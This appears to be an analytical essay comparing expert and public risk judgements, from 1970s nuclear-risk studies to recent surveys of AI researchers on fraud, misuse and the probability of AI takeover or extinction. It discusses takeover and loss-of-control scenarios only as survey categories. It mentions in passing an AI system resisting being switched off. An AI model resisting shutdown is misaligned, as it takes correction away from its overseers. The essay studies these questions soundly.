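The immediacy scale measures the time between exposure and injury, so it doesn't separate current harms from future ones. A car crash kills at once and smoking kills decades later, but both are killing people now. An AI takeover hasn't happened, but if it did, its deaths might follow immediately, which would put it at the same end of the scale as a car crash. The list also contained only activities and technologies that people were already using. These studies therefore can't show whether people give more weight to harms already occurring than to harms that may come later.

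These studies suggest that, if experts judge risk as the public does, vividness and fear should lead them to give more weight to catastrophic risks. Fraud with a cloned voice is a new version of an old crime, harms victims one at a time and rarely kills anyone. An AI takeover would be new, poorly understood, uncontrollable and catastrophic, so it should score near the top for both dread and unfamiliarity. However, advocates of work on catastrophic risks often complain that people neglect them.

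### Fifteen experts and the death statistics

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked whether experts do judge risk that way. They gave the 30 items to 15 experts and three lay groups (League members, students, and members of the Active Club, a club of business and professional people). For 25 of the items, they also found technical estimates of the number of Americans killed each year.

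The experts' ratings followed those estimates of annual deaths closely, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlations for the lay groups were 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*). Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with annual deaths accounts for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only 25% to 38% in the lay groups'.

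The experts' risk ratings had no relationship with any of the nine qualities. Their answers on the nine scales were much like everyone else's, and they too considered nuclear power involuntary, uncontrollable and dreadful, but they didn't treat those qualities as part of its risk. For the League members and students, by contrast, the researchers could predict risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, severity and the respondents' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and a disastrous one, without using immediacy.

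The difference was clearest for nuclear power, which the League members and students ranked as the riskiest of the 30 items and the Active Club ranked eighth. The experts considered it much less risky. Asked how many people nuclear power would kill in a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents said more than 10,000, and over 25% said at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. It estimated that, with 100 reactors running, such an accident had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in a given year.

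Whether the public was ignoring expected harm depends on how many deaths people expected. In Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths. One accident every 40 years that killed 2 million people would average 50,000 deaths a year, about as many as motor vehicles caused in the United States at the time. Someone who believed this could rank nuclear power alongside cars on expected deaths alone. If each accident killed 200,000 people, the average would be 5,000 a year, and anyone who expected that and still put nuclear power first must have been giving extra weight to catastrophe, or to something else such as the lack of consent.

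Annual deaths are also only one way to define risk. A count for an average year leaves out disasters unless someone adds the expected deaths from accidents that have not happened, which for reactors were estimated with models. The count also gives no extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. In his guide to risk controversies, published by the National Academies, Fischhoff called the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived and described laypeople and experts as solving different problems. The correlation of 0.92 shows that the experts chose to estimate annual deaths. It is little evidence of how well they would judge a hazard whose deaths all lie in the future, because they would have no death counts to draw on.

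Slovic and colleagues had reasons to doubt experts in such cases. In one experiment, mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience estimated why cars fail to start, using a diagram of possible causes. Those with the full diagram attributed 44% of failures to the starting system, the ignition, mischief or "other". Mechanics whose diagram left out the first three should have assigned all 44% to "other", but they assigned it only 22%. In another study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

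The Reactor Safety Study had the same weakness. An official review concluded that its error bands were too narrow, though the reviewers could not say by how much. The physicist John Holdren argued that reactors are so complex that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis makes the tiny calculated probabilities meaningless. For a rare catastrophe, the risk from an error in the analysis can easily be larger than the calculated risk. If, for example, there is a 1% chance that the analysts missed something important, and in that case the true probability of the worst accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, then the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000 a year, some twenty times the calculated one.

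Slovic and colleagues did not conclude that the public was right about nuclear power. Vivid images of disaster can inflate public fear, and people who build a reactor can miss its weaknesses because they are familiar with the design. The researchers observed that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station strengthened the views of both sides. Some people took it as proof that a meltdown was possible, and others as proof that the safety systems worked.

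### A challenge to the experts' advantage

In *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, Rowe and Wright (2001) reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judged risk differently or more accurately, although many researchers had accepted for two decades that experts were more accurate.

Their objections are fairly damaging. Only the study with 15 experts had compared both groups with an external measure of accuracy. Its experts had to rate mountain climbing, spray cans, surgery and nuclear power, and nobody has professional knowledge of them all. The researchers also asked for ratings of "risk" but scored them against deaths, without making that standard clear to the lay groups. A student who rated nuclear power as high risk because they considered it uncontrollable had interpreted the question reasonably. People know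 a fair amount about deaths when asked directly, although Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that they overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones.

Even the direction of the difference varied between studies. The 15 experts rated 26 of the 30 hazards higher than every lay group did, whereas toxicologists, nuclear scientists and most other specialists in later studies saw less risk than the public. The 15 experts' higher ratings may largely come from the scale. The least risky item always gets 10, so the wider range of numbers the experts used raised nearly all their other ratings.

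Experts and the public also differ in ways other than expertise. In a Dutch study of the millennium bug, 93% of the computer experts were men, compared with 63% of the laypeople, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. Sex and education correlate with risk ratings in general, so a gap between such groups may have little to do with knowledge of computers. These problems mean that, in 2001, hardly anyone had checked whether experts judge risks better than the public, though they don't prove that experts are no better.

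### Underwriters and helicopter pilots

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) designed a fairer test in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*. They compared expert judgments from life insurance underwriters, whose job is to assess people's chances of dying, with lay judgments from university students. Both groups estimated frequencies of death directly, which removed the ambiguity of "risk".

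The students and the underwriters both ranked the causes of death in roughly the right order, and both overestimated how likely people were to die from them. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters were better at estimating how many times more deaths one cause produced than another, but both groups made these ratios too small. For anyone setting priorities, underestimating the ratios may matter more than getting the order wrong. A government that ranks the largest danger first, but thinks it is ten times as large as the smallest when it is a thousand times as large, will spread its money far too evenly.

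Helicopter pilots did better than underwriters in relative terms. In *Aviation Risk Perception*, Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) compared 36 experienced Turkish pilots, who averaged 2,412 flying hours, with 28 trainees, who averaged 55. All were men with the same military education, which removed most of the differences Rowe and Wright had complained about, though not age. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 incidents from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each incident had occurred.

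The average correlation was 0.29 for the pilots and −0.04 for the trainees, so experience helped. Electrical failures, for example, accounted for none of the recorded incidents, but the trainees gave them 50 points and the pilots gave them 30. The researchers suspect that training had misled the trainees, because instructors discuss very rare causes of accidents about as much as common ones.

The correlation of 0.29 is weak, partly because the pilots did not equate risk with frequency. They gave their highest average rating, 81, to a tail rotor shaft breaking, which made up 3.7% of incidents, and only 59 to a drop in power, which made up 11.1%. Among incidents of equal frequency, they gave higher ratings to those they thought more likely to injure or kill, with an average partial correlation of 0.43. The pilots were apparently combining probability with severity, as an expected-harm calculation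 does, so a comparison with frequency alone understates how well they judged. But Thomson and colleagues had no independent measure of severity, so they could not tell whether the pilots combined the two correctly.

Better knowledge of the risks did not make participants more cautious. Across both groups, people with more flying hours chose the riskier option more often in five imagined situations, such as flying in bad weather to catch a plane home. The researchers suggest that overconfidence may explain this. Another possibility is that experienced pilots can handle situations that would endanger a trainee.

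### When experience produces accuracy

Bolger and Wright had proposed an explanation for such mixed results in 1994, after reviewing studies of experts' judgement, six of which showed good performance and nine poor. They argued that experts judge well only when two conditions hold. The task must resemble what the experts do at work (ecological validity), and the field must provide data and feedback from which people can correct their judgements (learnability). If either condition is missing, a professional may do no better than a novice.

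Weather forecasters predict rain every day, find out within hours whether they were right and have years of practice with numerical probabilities. Underwriters also get practice, but little feedback. Wright and colleagues explain that insurers judge trainee underwriters by how closely they agree with senior ones, and that a bad decision may come to light only when a customer dies 20 years into a 25-year policy. Agreement with senior colleagues is a poor substitute for feedback because it can make a whole profession confident in the same mistake.

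Feedback helps only if people use it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, yet they were no better than anyone else at judging how often certain hands occur, probably because they had no reason to pay attention. Feedback can also mislead. A waiter who expects a poor tip from some customers may give them worse service, get a poor tip and conclude that he is good at reading people.

The theory is weak in that Bolger and Wright fitted it to results they already had, and the later paper's claim that underwriting is hard to learn rests partly on the underwriters' poor performance. The study of pilots supports the theory better because the researchers argued in advance that aviation offers good feedback. After each accident, a committee investigates, estimates how much pilots, equipment and maintenance each contributed, and sends its report to every unit. Pilots can therefore learn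 about rare events without experiencing them.

Only some people are reasonably well placed to learn about AI-enabled fraud from experience. A bank analyst who blocks suspicious payments sees many cases and often hears from customers when she has made a mistake, so her judgement of which payments are fraudulent should improve. The national total is much harder to learn, because many victims never report the crime and may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. The sevenfold gap between the FBI's figure for 2025 and the Consumer Federation of America's suggests that specialists haven't learned the total yet. A machine-learning researcher is even worse placed, because designing models gives her no feedback about fraud, so her estimate of its cost deserves no special trust.

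Experts get almost no direct feedback on their forecasts of an AI takeover. One has never happened, nobody could learn from repeated cases, and a successful takeover might leave no one to correct the forecasts. The waiter's problem arises here too. If companies add safeguards because experts warned them, and no takeover follows, the warning may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked, so optimists and pessimists can both claim to have been right.

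Investigating smaller failures could help, as it does in aviation. Yet Thomson and colleagues point out that learning from rare accidents is easier when the underlying risk stays constant, and the chance that a helicopter's hydraulic system fails may hardly change for years. AI systems change with every new model, so lessons from an old one may no longer apply. Experts can learn more about parts of the problem, such as whether the next model will be able to complete a certain task, because they find out within months. But they have no record to learn from when they judge how those parts combine into a catastrophe.

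Where learning is impossible, Wright and colleagues recommend at least checking that judgements are coherent. For example, an expert should not give a takeover by 2030 a higher probability than a takeover by 2040. This check will catch some careless answers, but coherent probabilities can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

Experts get little feedback on their estimates of catastrophic risk, which is a reason to distrust low estimates as well as high ones. An AI researcher who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 0.01% has had no more feedback than one who puts it at 10%. In the early 1990s, British politicians selectively quoted experts to reassure people that beef from herds with "mad cow disease" was safe to eat, and the experts' predictions of the human death toll proved poor.

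### AI experts and the German public on 71 scenarios

None of these studies covered AI. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) used a simplified form of the psychometric method to compare 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short scenarios about AI in ten years' time, from "creates many jobs" to "destroys humanity". Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value, meaning how positive or negative the development would be if it came true. They didn't include scales for dread, control or newness, so the study can't show whether those qualities affected the answers.

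The researchers converted the six-point answers to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts rated the scenarios as more likely (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5) than the public did. Both groups gave them a negative overall value, −4 for the experts and −20 for the public. These averages depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers included, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the averages themselves.

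Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much perceived risk and benefit contributed to overall value. Benefit had about three times as much weight as risk among experts (0.623 against −0.195) and about twice as much among the public (0.703 against −0.361). The researchers conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

This is true only when the analysis compares people. Experts who see AI in general as risky value it only slightly less than their colleagues do. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the analysis with scenarios in place of people, and the weights on risk became nearly equal, at −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public. Experts marked down the riskier scenarios about as heavily as the public did. The second analysis is more relevant to setting priorities among AI risks, because that involves comparing scenarios, and it shows little sign that experts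 are unusually indifferent to risk.

The results for individual scenarios are more informative than the averages.

| In 10 years, AI … | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Value (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −92 / −66 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 | −59 / −33 |
| determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 | −45 / −51 |
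| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −51 / −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −78 / −43 |
| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −81 / −43 |

The experts thought criminal misuse and discrimination, which are already happening, were much more likely than the public did, and loss of control and extinction much less likely. Both groups gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating of all 71 scenarios. If people rated risks by how much they dread them, extinction would be expected to rank higher, even among the public, though the question about personal risk may have drawn attention to more ordinary threats.

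The experts' risk ratings seem to have depended mostly on likelihood, so the table may not show that AI experts put immediate harms first. The experts gave ten scenarios a value below −50. They considered six of these likely, and gave them average risk ratings from 58 to 78. They considered the other four, including extinction and loss of control, unlikely, and gave them average ratings from 23 to 44. Severity could make little difference, because a scale with six boxes can't show how much worse some outcomes are than others. Extinction would be vastly worse than any plausible amount of crime, yet both received values close to the bottom. In the studies of the 1970s, participants could write any number, so they could rate one hazard a thousand times riskier than another.

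A likelihood rating of −76 is an average answer between the lowest box and the next one up, not a probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, roughly Hubinger's figure, might well have ticked one of those boxes, and so might someone who thought it impossible, though the two would reach very different conclusions about expected harm. The table therefore shows that these experts generally consider extinction unlikely, which few people dispute, but not whether they consider it unlikely enough to rank below fraud.

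The expert sample also limits the conclusions. Brauner and colleagues wrote to about 450 AI researchers, starting with their own academic networks, and asked them to pass the invitation on. Of the 119 whose answers they kept, 77 were from Germany and 10 from the Netherlands. Half had five years' experience or less, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public sample, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Rowe and Wright criticised this kind of mismatch. The answers also predate the models of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' views.

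Each expert saw only 15 scenarios, so about 25 experts rated each one. Their answers varied so widely that an average from 25 people has a margin of error of roughly 25 points either way. The 56-point gap between experts and the public on the likelihood of extinction is too large to be explained by chance, but the 11-point difference between extinction and criminal misuse in the experts' value ratings could easily be due to chance. A sample like this can reveal large differences between one network of researchers and the German public, but it can't establish what proportion of the world's AI researchers hold any of these views. Larger surveys that ask researchers what worries them are a better source for that.

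## Questionnaire surveys of AI researchers

Two large surveys often quoted in debates about AI researchers' priorities appear to conflict. In a 2024 survey, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. In a 2023 survey, half the respondents put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. Neither survey reflects experience with the models of 2026.

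### What worries researchers most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers to find out whether the prominent voices in the public debate represent the field. They collected 43,325 papers on artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing, posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. They randomly selected 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and sent each an invitation and two reminders, with no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 of these responses.

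The response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team used answers from only 4.3% of those invited. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. They named 92 countries, led by the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), but the questionnaire was only in English. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI. The sample also included social scientists who study AI and people who apply it in other sciences.

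One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", received 3,718 written answers. A researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. The team then coded every answer by hand, giving each up to three codes. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the main coder, explains that the team tried automated sorting first and found that hand coding captured more, though it involved some subjective judgement. The team does not report how often two coders agreed.

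| Selected categories | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

Existential risk ranked 16th. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and policy. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

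However, every share in the table is small. Malicious use, the most common worry, came up only three times as often as existential risk, and fraud came up about a quarter as often as existential risk. A headline saying "fewer than 1% of AI researchers worry most about fraud" would therefore be as accurate as the one about extinction, and about as misleading. Someone worried about scams could have written "criminals" and been counted under malicious use.

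Answers about powerful future systems were also spread over several categories. Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment add up to 10.4%, almost level with malicious use. A merged category would contain at most that share, because the sum counts an answer twice if it has two of these codes. The minimum is 4.0%, if every answer in the three smaller categories also had the code for alignment and control. The team did merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers had at least one of these codes. The same degree of overlap would leave between 9% and 10% for the merged category on future systems. The true overlap is probably greater, since a person who fears losing control of AI may well mention extinction in the same sentence.

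Not everyone in the merged category feared a catastrophe either. The team's example for "advanced AI" is a respondent who only found artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the most interesting one". So the share of researchers who worry most about losing control of AI is probably between 3.4% and 10%. Even 10% would be far smaller than the share who worry most about how people use AI.

The other answers can't all be counted as worries about immediate harms, because the codes record only the subject of a worry, not its severity or immediacy. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen would presumably count under malicious use. The team filed an answer about AI worsening global warming "to the point society fails" under "environment", and a prediction of massive unemployment under "impact on jobs". Karanam adds that few of the people who mentioned misuse described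 a specific case. The survey therefore can't show how many researchers put immediate harms ahead of catastrophic risks.

Respondents' answers varied somewhat with their beliefs about where AI is heading. About 51% agreed that AGI, which the questionnaire left undefined, is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). This fits the earlier finding that much of the public dispute is about how capable AI will become. But 95% of those who agreed named something other than existential risk or alignment. Those who agreed were also more likely to worry about privacy (5% against 2%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expecting powerful AI makes people neglect ordinary harms.

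The survey also let respondents choose any number of possible negative effects from a list. They most often chose disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public had chosen in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. After these, the public chose worse customer service, while the researchers chose reduced social interaction. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely because the researchers came from all over the world, though they found no large differences between British researchers and the rest.

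### How likely researchers think extinction is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, most recently in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the 2024 results were coming soon, but the group had posted none on its blog by May 2026. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models the survey's extinction question and still used answers from 2023 as its measure of human opinion.

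The latest published results are in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran the survey in October 2023. They invited about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk, and offered payment, usually $50. About 15% of those invited, 2,778 people, took part.

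Almost every participant answered two questions about outcomes on the scale of extinction. The first asked them to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Participants then divided 100% among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second question, the researchers randomly assigned participants one of three versions, each asking for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

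| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

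The third row's median for extinction from inability to control AI is 10%, twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because inability to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction and so can't be more probable. Most people give round numbers, and hardly anyone answered between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share rose by only four percentage points, which could be chance. If the difference is real, naming a cause may have made the outcome more vivid.

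Other answers changed far more with the wording. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead, they put the date at 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why they are almost 70 years apart. The extinction figures are stable by comparison, but they are still only rough guesses.

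These estimates also combine extinction with people permanently losing control of their future. Grace concedes in the *FAQ* that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to each, and some participants wrote in other kinds of catastrophe. A newspaper that reports a "5% chance of extinction" from this survey omits the loss of control that the question also asked about.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer to the question about AI advances in general was 16.2%, much higher than the median, because a minority gave very large probabilities. The average is the right figure for an expected-harm calculation that weights all participants equally, but the median better describes the typical researcher.

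### What the same researchers consider concerning

Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 of the participants how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was:

- 86% for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes
- 79% for manipulation of public opinion on a large scale
- 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses
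- 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations
- 71% for worsening economic inequality

More than 30% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about each of the other six scenarios. These included biased systems making injustice worse, a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, and people losing economic power or meaning after machines take over nearly all work.

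False information ranks first here, as it does among the specific harms in the UCL survey if deliberate or careless misuse is set aside. But an engineered virus, a standard example of catastrophic risk, ranks above inequality, which AI may already be worsening. Grace and colleagues point out that these answers don't show whether participants called a scenario concerning because it was likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. Participants could also give every scenario the top rating, so 86% for deepfakes doesn't mean that 86% would rank deepfakes above viruses.

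One set of questions came closer to asking about priorities. Participants read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system will give its users exactly what they ask for, which may not be what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But participants didn't generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems. Many researchers evidently distinguish between the importance of a danger and the value of working on it now.

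Seventy percent of participants thought society should give AI safety research higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined this research as any work aimed mainly at reducing risks from AI. Half the participants saw bias listed among the examples and half didn't, which had no effect on the result. Because the definition covered AI risks of every kind, the 70% could include both people who prioritize immediate harms and people who prioritize catastrophic risks.

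### How 5% and 3% can both be true

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 97 put the probability of extinction at 5% and are almost certain that AI-generated falsehoods will damage elections. The other three put extinction at 50%. The group's median estimate is 5%. When asked what worries them most, the 97 name misinformation and the three name extinction, so the share naming extinction is 3%. If the 97 all raised their estimate to 10%, the median would double, but that share might not change.

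The two questions measure different things. Respondents can estimate the probability of one outcome on its own, but to name their top worry they must compare it with everything else that might go wrong. Nearly everyone can therefore take a danger fairly seriously while almost no one names it first. A similar pattern appeared in Grace and colleagues' own survey, where the typical participant gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 5% chance and deepfakes were the most widespread concern.

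A 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, so if the imaginary 97 meant the figure literally and ranked dangers by expected deaths, they would have named extinction. Perhaps they named the harm they considered most likely, or the one they thought about most often. They might also give less weight to a distant harm, or believe that nothing useful can be done about it yet, as the answers about Russell's problem suggest some researchers do.

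Or respondents might not have meant the 5% literally. People with little practice using probabilities may write "5%" for anything they consider unlikely but can't rule out. Grace doubts this, because she thinks someone who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. But she acknowledges one experiment in which estimates of extinction fell almost a millionfold when respondents saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". If most researchers actually believed the risk was that low, they would be right to name misinformation even if they were judging by expected deaths. Neither survey asked people to explain how their probabilities related to their worries.

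### Objections to the extinction questions

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from AI researchers soon after the first results appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who expect doom, and he objected to the assumption that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it. He said the survey never specified how AI might cause extinction, and that such vague notions serve as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems.

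The results weaken some of these objections. Only the question about long-run effects required Dietterich's assumption, and a smaller share of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on that question than on any of the three versions without the assumption. One of those three specified a cause, though a broad one, and the probabilities were no lower. Dietterich's objection that most respondents were not carefully analyzing risk still stands, and Grace largely accepts it. She calls experts' predictions inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that they still refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Rough guesses are enough to refute that claim, but not to decide how to split a budget between fraud and loss of control.

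Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who rejected the pause letter, pointed out that the six venues didn't include the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish at those conferences are the most likely to put immediate harms first, so leaving them out matters more for a ranking of concerns than for a forecast of when machines will do a given task. Mitchell also suspected that junior researchers are more likely to respond, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

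Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which belong to a movement that treats AI as a leading existential threat. Grace told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. She adds in the *FAQ* that such surveys are easy to fund, so there is little reason to please donors, and that the team spent around $100,000 paying participants to make the sample more representative.

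O'Donovan and colleagues also take a policy position, arguing that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Their headline result supports that position. Each team's outlook could have affected which questions it asked, even if it acted in good faith. Asking for the probability of extinction brings extinction to mind, and an open question about worries favours whatever respondents have read about recently.

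Surveys by other teams are a useful check. Grace and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues asked 524 researchers the same question about long-run effects in 2019 and found a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Both results suggest that serious concern is common but not the majority view.

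### Who chooses to answer

Most people invited to either large survey didn't reply, so the results would be biased if those who did were unusually worried or unusually relaxed. The UCL survey is weaker on this point. Grace's *FAQ* puts the UCL survey's response rate (the share of invited people whose answers the team used) at 4%, against 15% for her own. She also criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for not reporting any effort to measure non-response bias. AI Impacts looked up non-respondents and found, for example, that women were about two thirds as likely as average to take part and expected less extreme outcomes. But only about one in ten of those invited were women, so the effect on the overall results was small.

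Self-selection could change these figures considerably. If researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely as their colleagues to answer Grace's survey, their true share would be about 31%, not the 47% in the table. If researchers whose main worry is existential risk were twice as likely to answer the UCL survey, their true share would be 1.7%; if they were half as likely, it would be 6.6%. Even with bias of that size, giving extinction at least a 10% chance would still be a common view, and only a small minority would have existential risk as their main worry.

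Grace also argues that worried activists didn't produce the 5% median. Among participants who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, at most discussing them a few times, the median was also 5%. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it raises the possibility that 5% is what people say when they have no particular view. Participants who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, though they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

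Selection affects results far more when a group meets because of the risk itself. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25%, the average was 34%, and the lowest answer was at least 5%. Attendees were invited because they already worked on existential risk, so their median can't be taken as the opinion of AI experts generally.

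Their views on spending were less predictable. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the risk that a group of people would use AI to take over, for instance by establishing a permanent authoritarian state. They leaned slightly towards less effort on the risk of takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. The question was about extra effort, so the answers don't show which danger they considered greater.

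*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports even higher estimates from an audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event began, their median answer to a question adapted from Grace's survey was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, but also to changes in the wording and answer format and to more than two years of progress in AI. Even so, a tenfold difference on nearly the same question shows why figures for "experts" should not be quoted without saying how those people came to be in the sample.

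### Optimism and familiarity

Many AI researchers who expect good outcomes from AI still see some chance of disaster. In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

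Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) studied such combinations directly. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, on the perceived risks and benefits of AI among 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
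| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, and they outnumbered those with a plainly positive view by two to one. A researcher's enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous she thinks it is. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is consistent with this. Its 1,013 experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Neither the profiles of scientists nor Pew's regulation results separate immediate harms from catastrophic risks, so they are evidence of how worried experts are, but not of which risks they prioritize.

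Another possibility is that researchers rarely name existential risk because they haven't studied it. In Field's survey of 111 experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). The post argues from this that a lack of worry among researchers doesn't make the risk low. That is correct, but the figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and someone can expect an AI system to resist being switched off without having heard the term. Grace's data also suggest that greater familiarity would not change researchers' estimates much, since people who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar estimates to people who hadn't.

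### After 2024

All of these broad surveys of researchers predate the models of 2026. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may have moved towards caution, but the questions differ, and so may the kinds of respondents. Support for a slowdown could come from worry about jobs or misinformation as easily as from fear of extinction.

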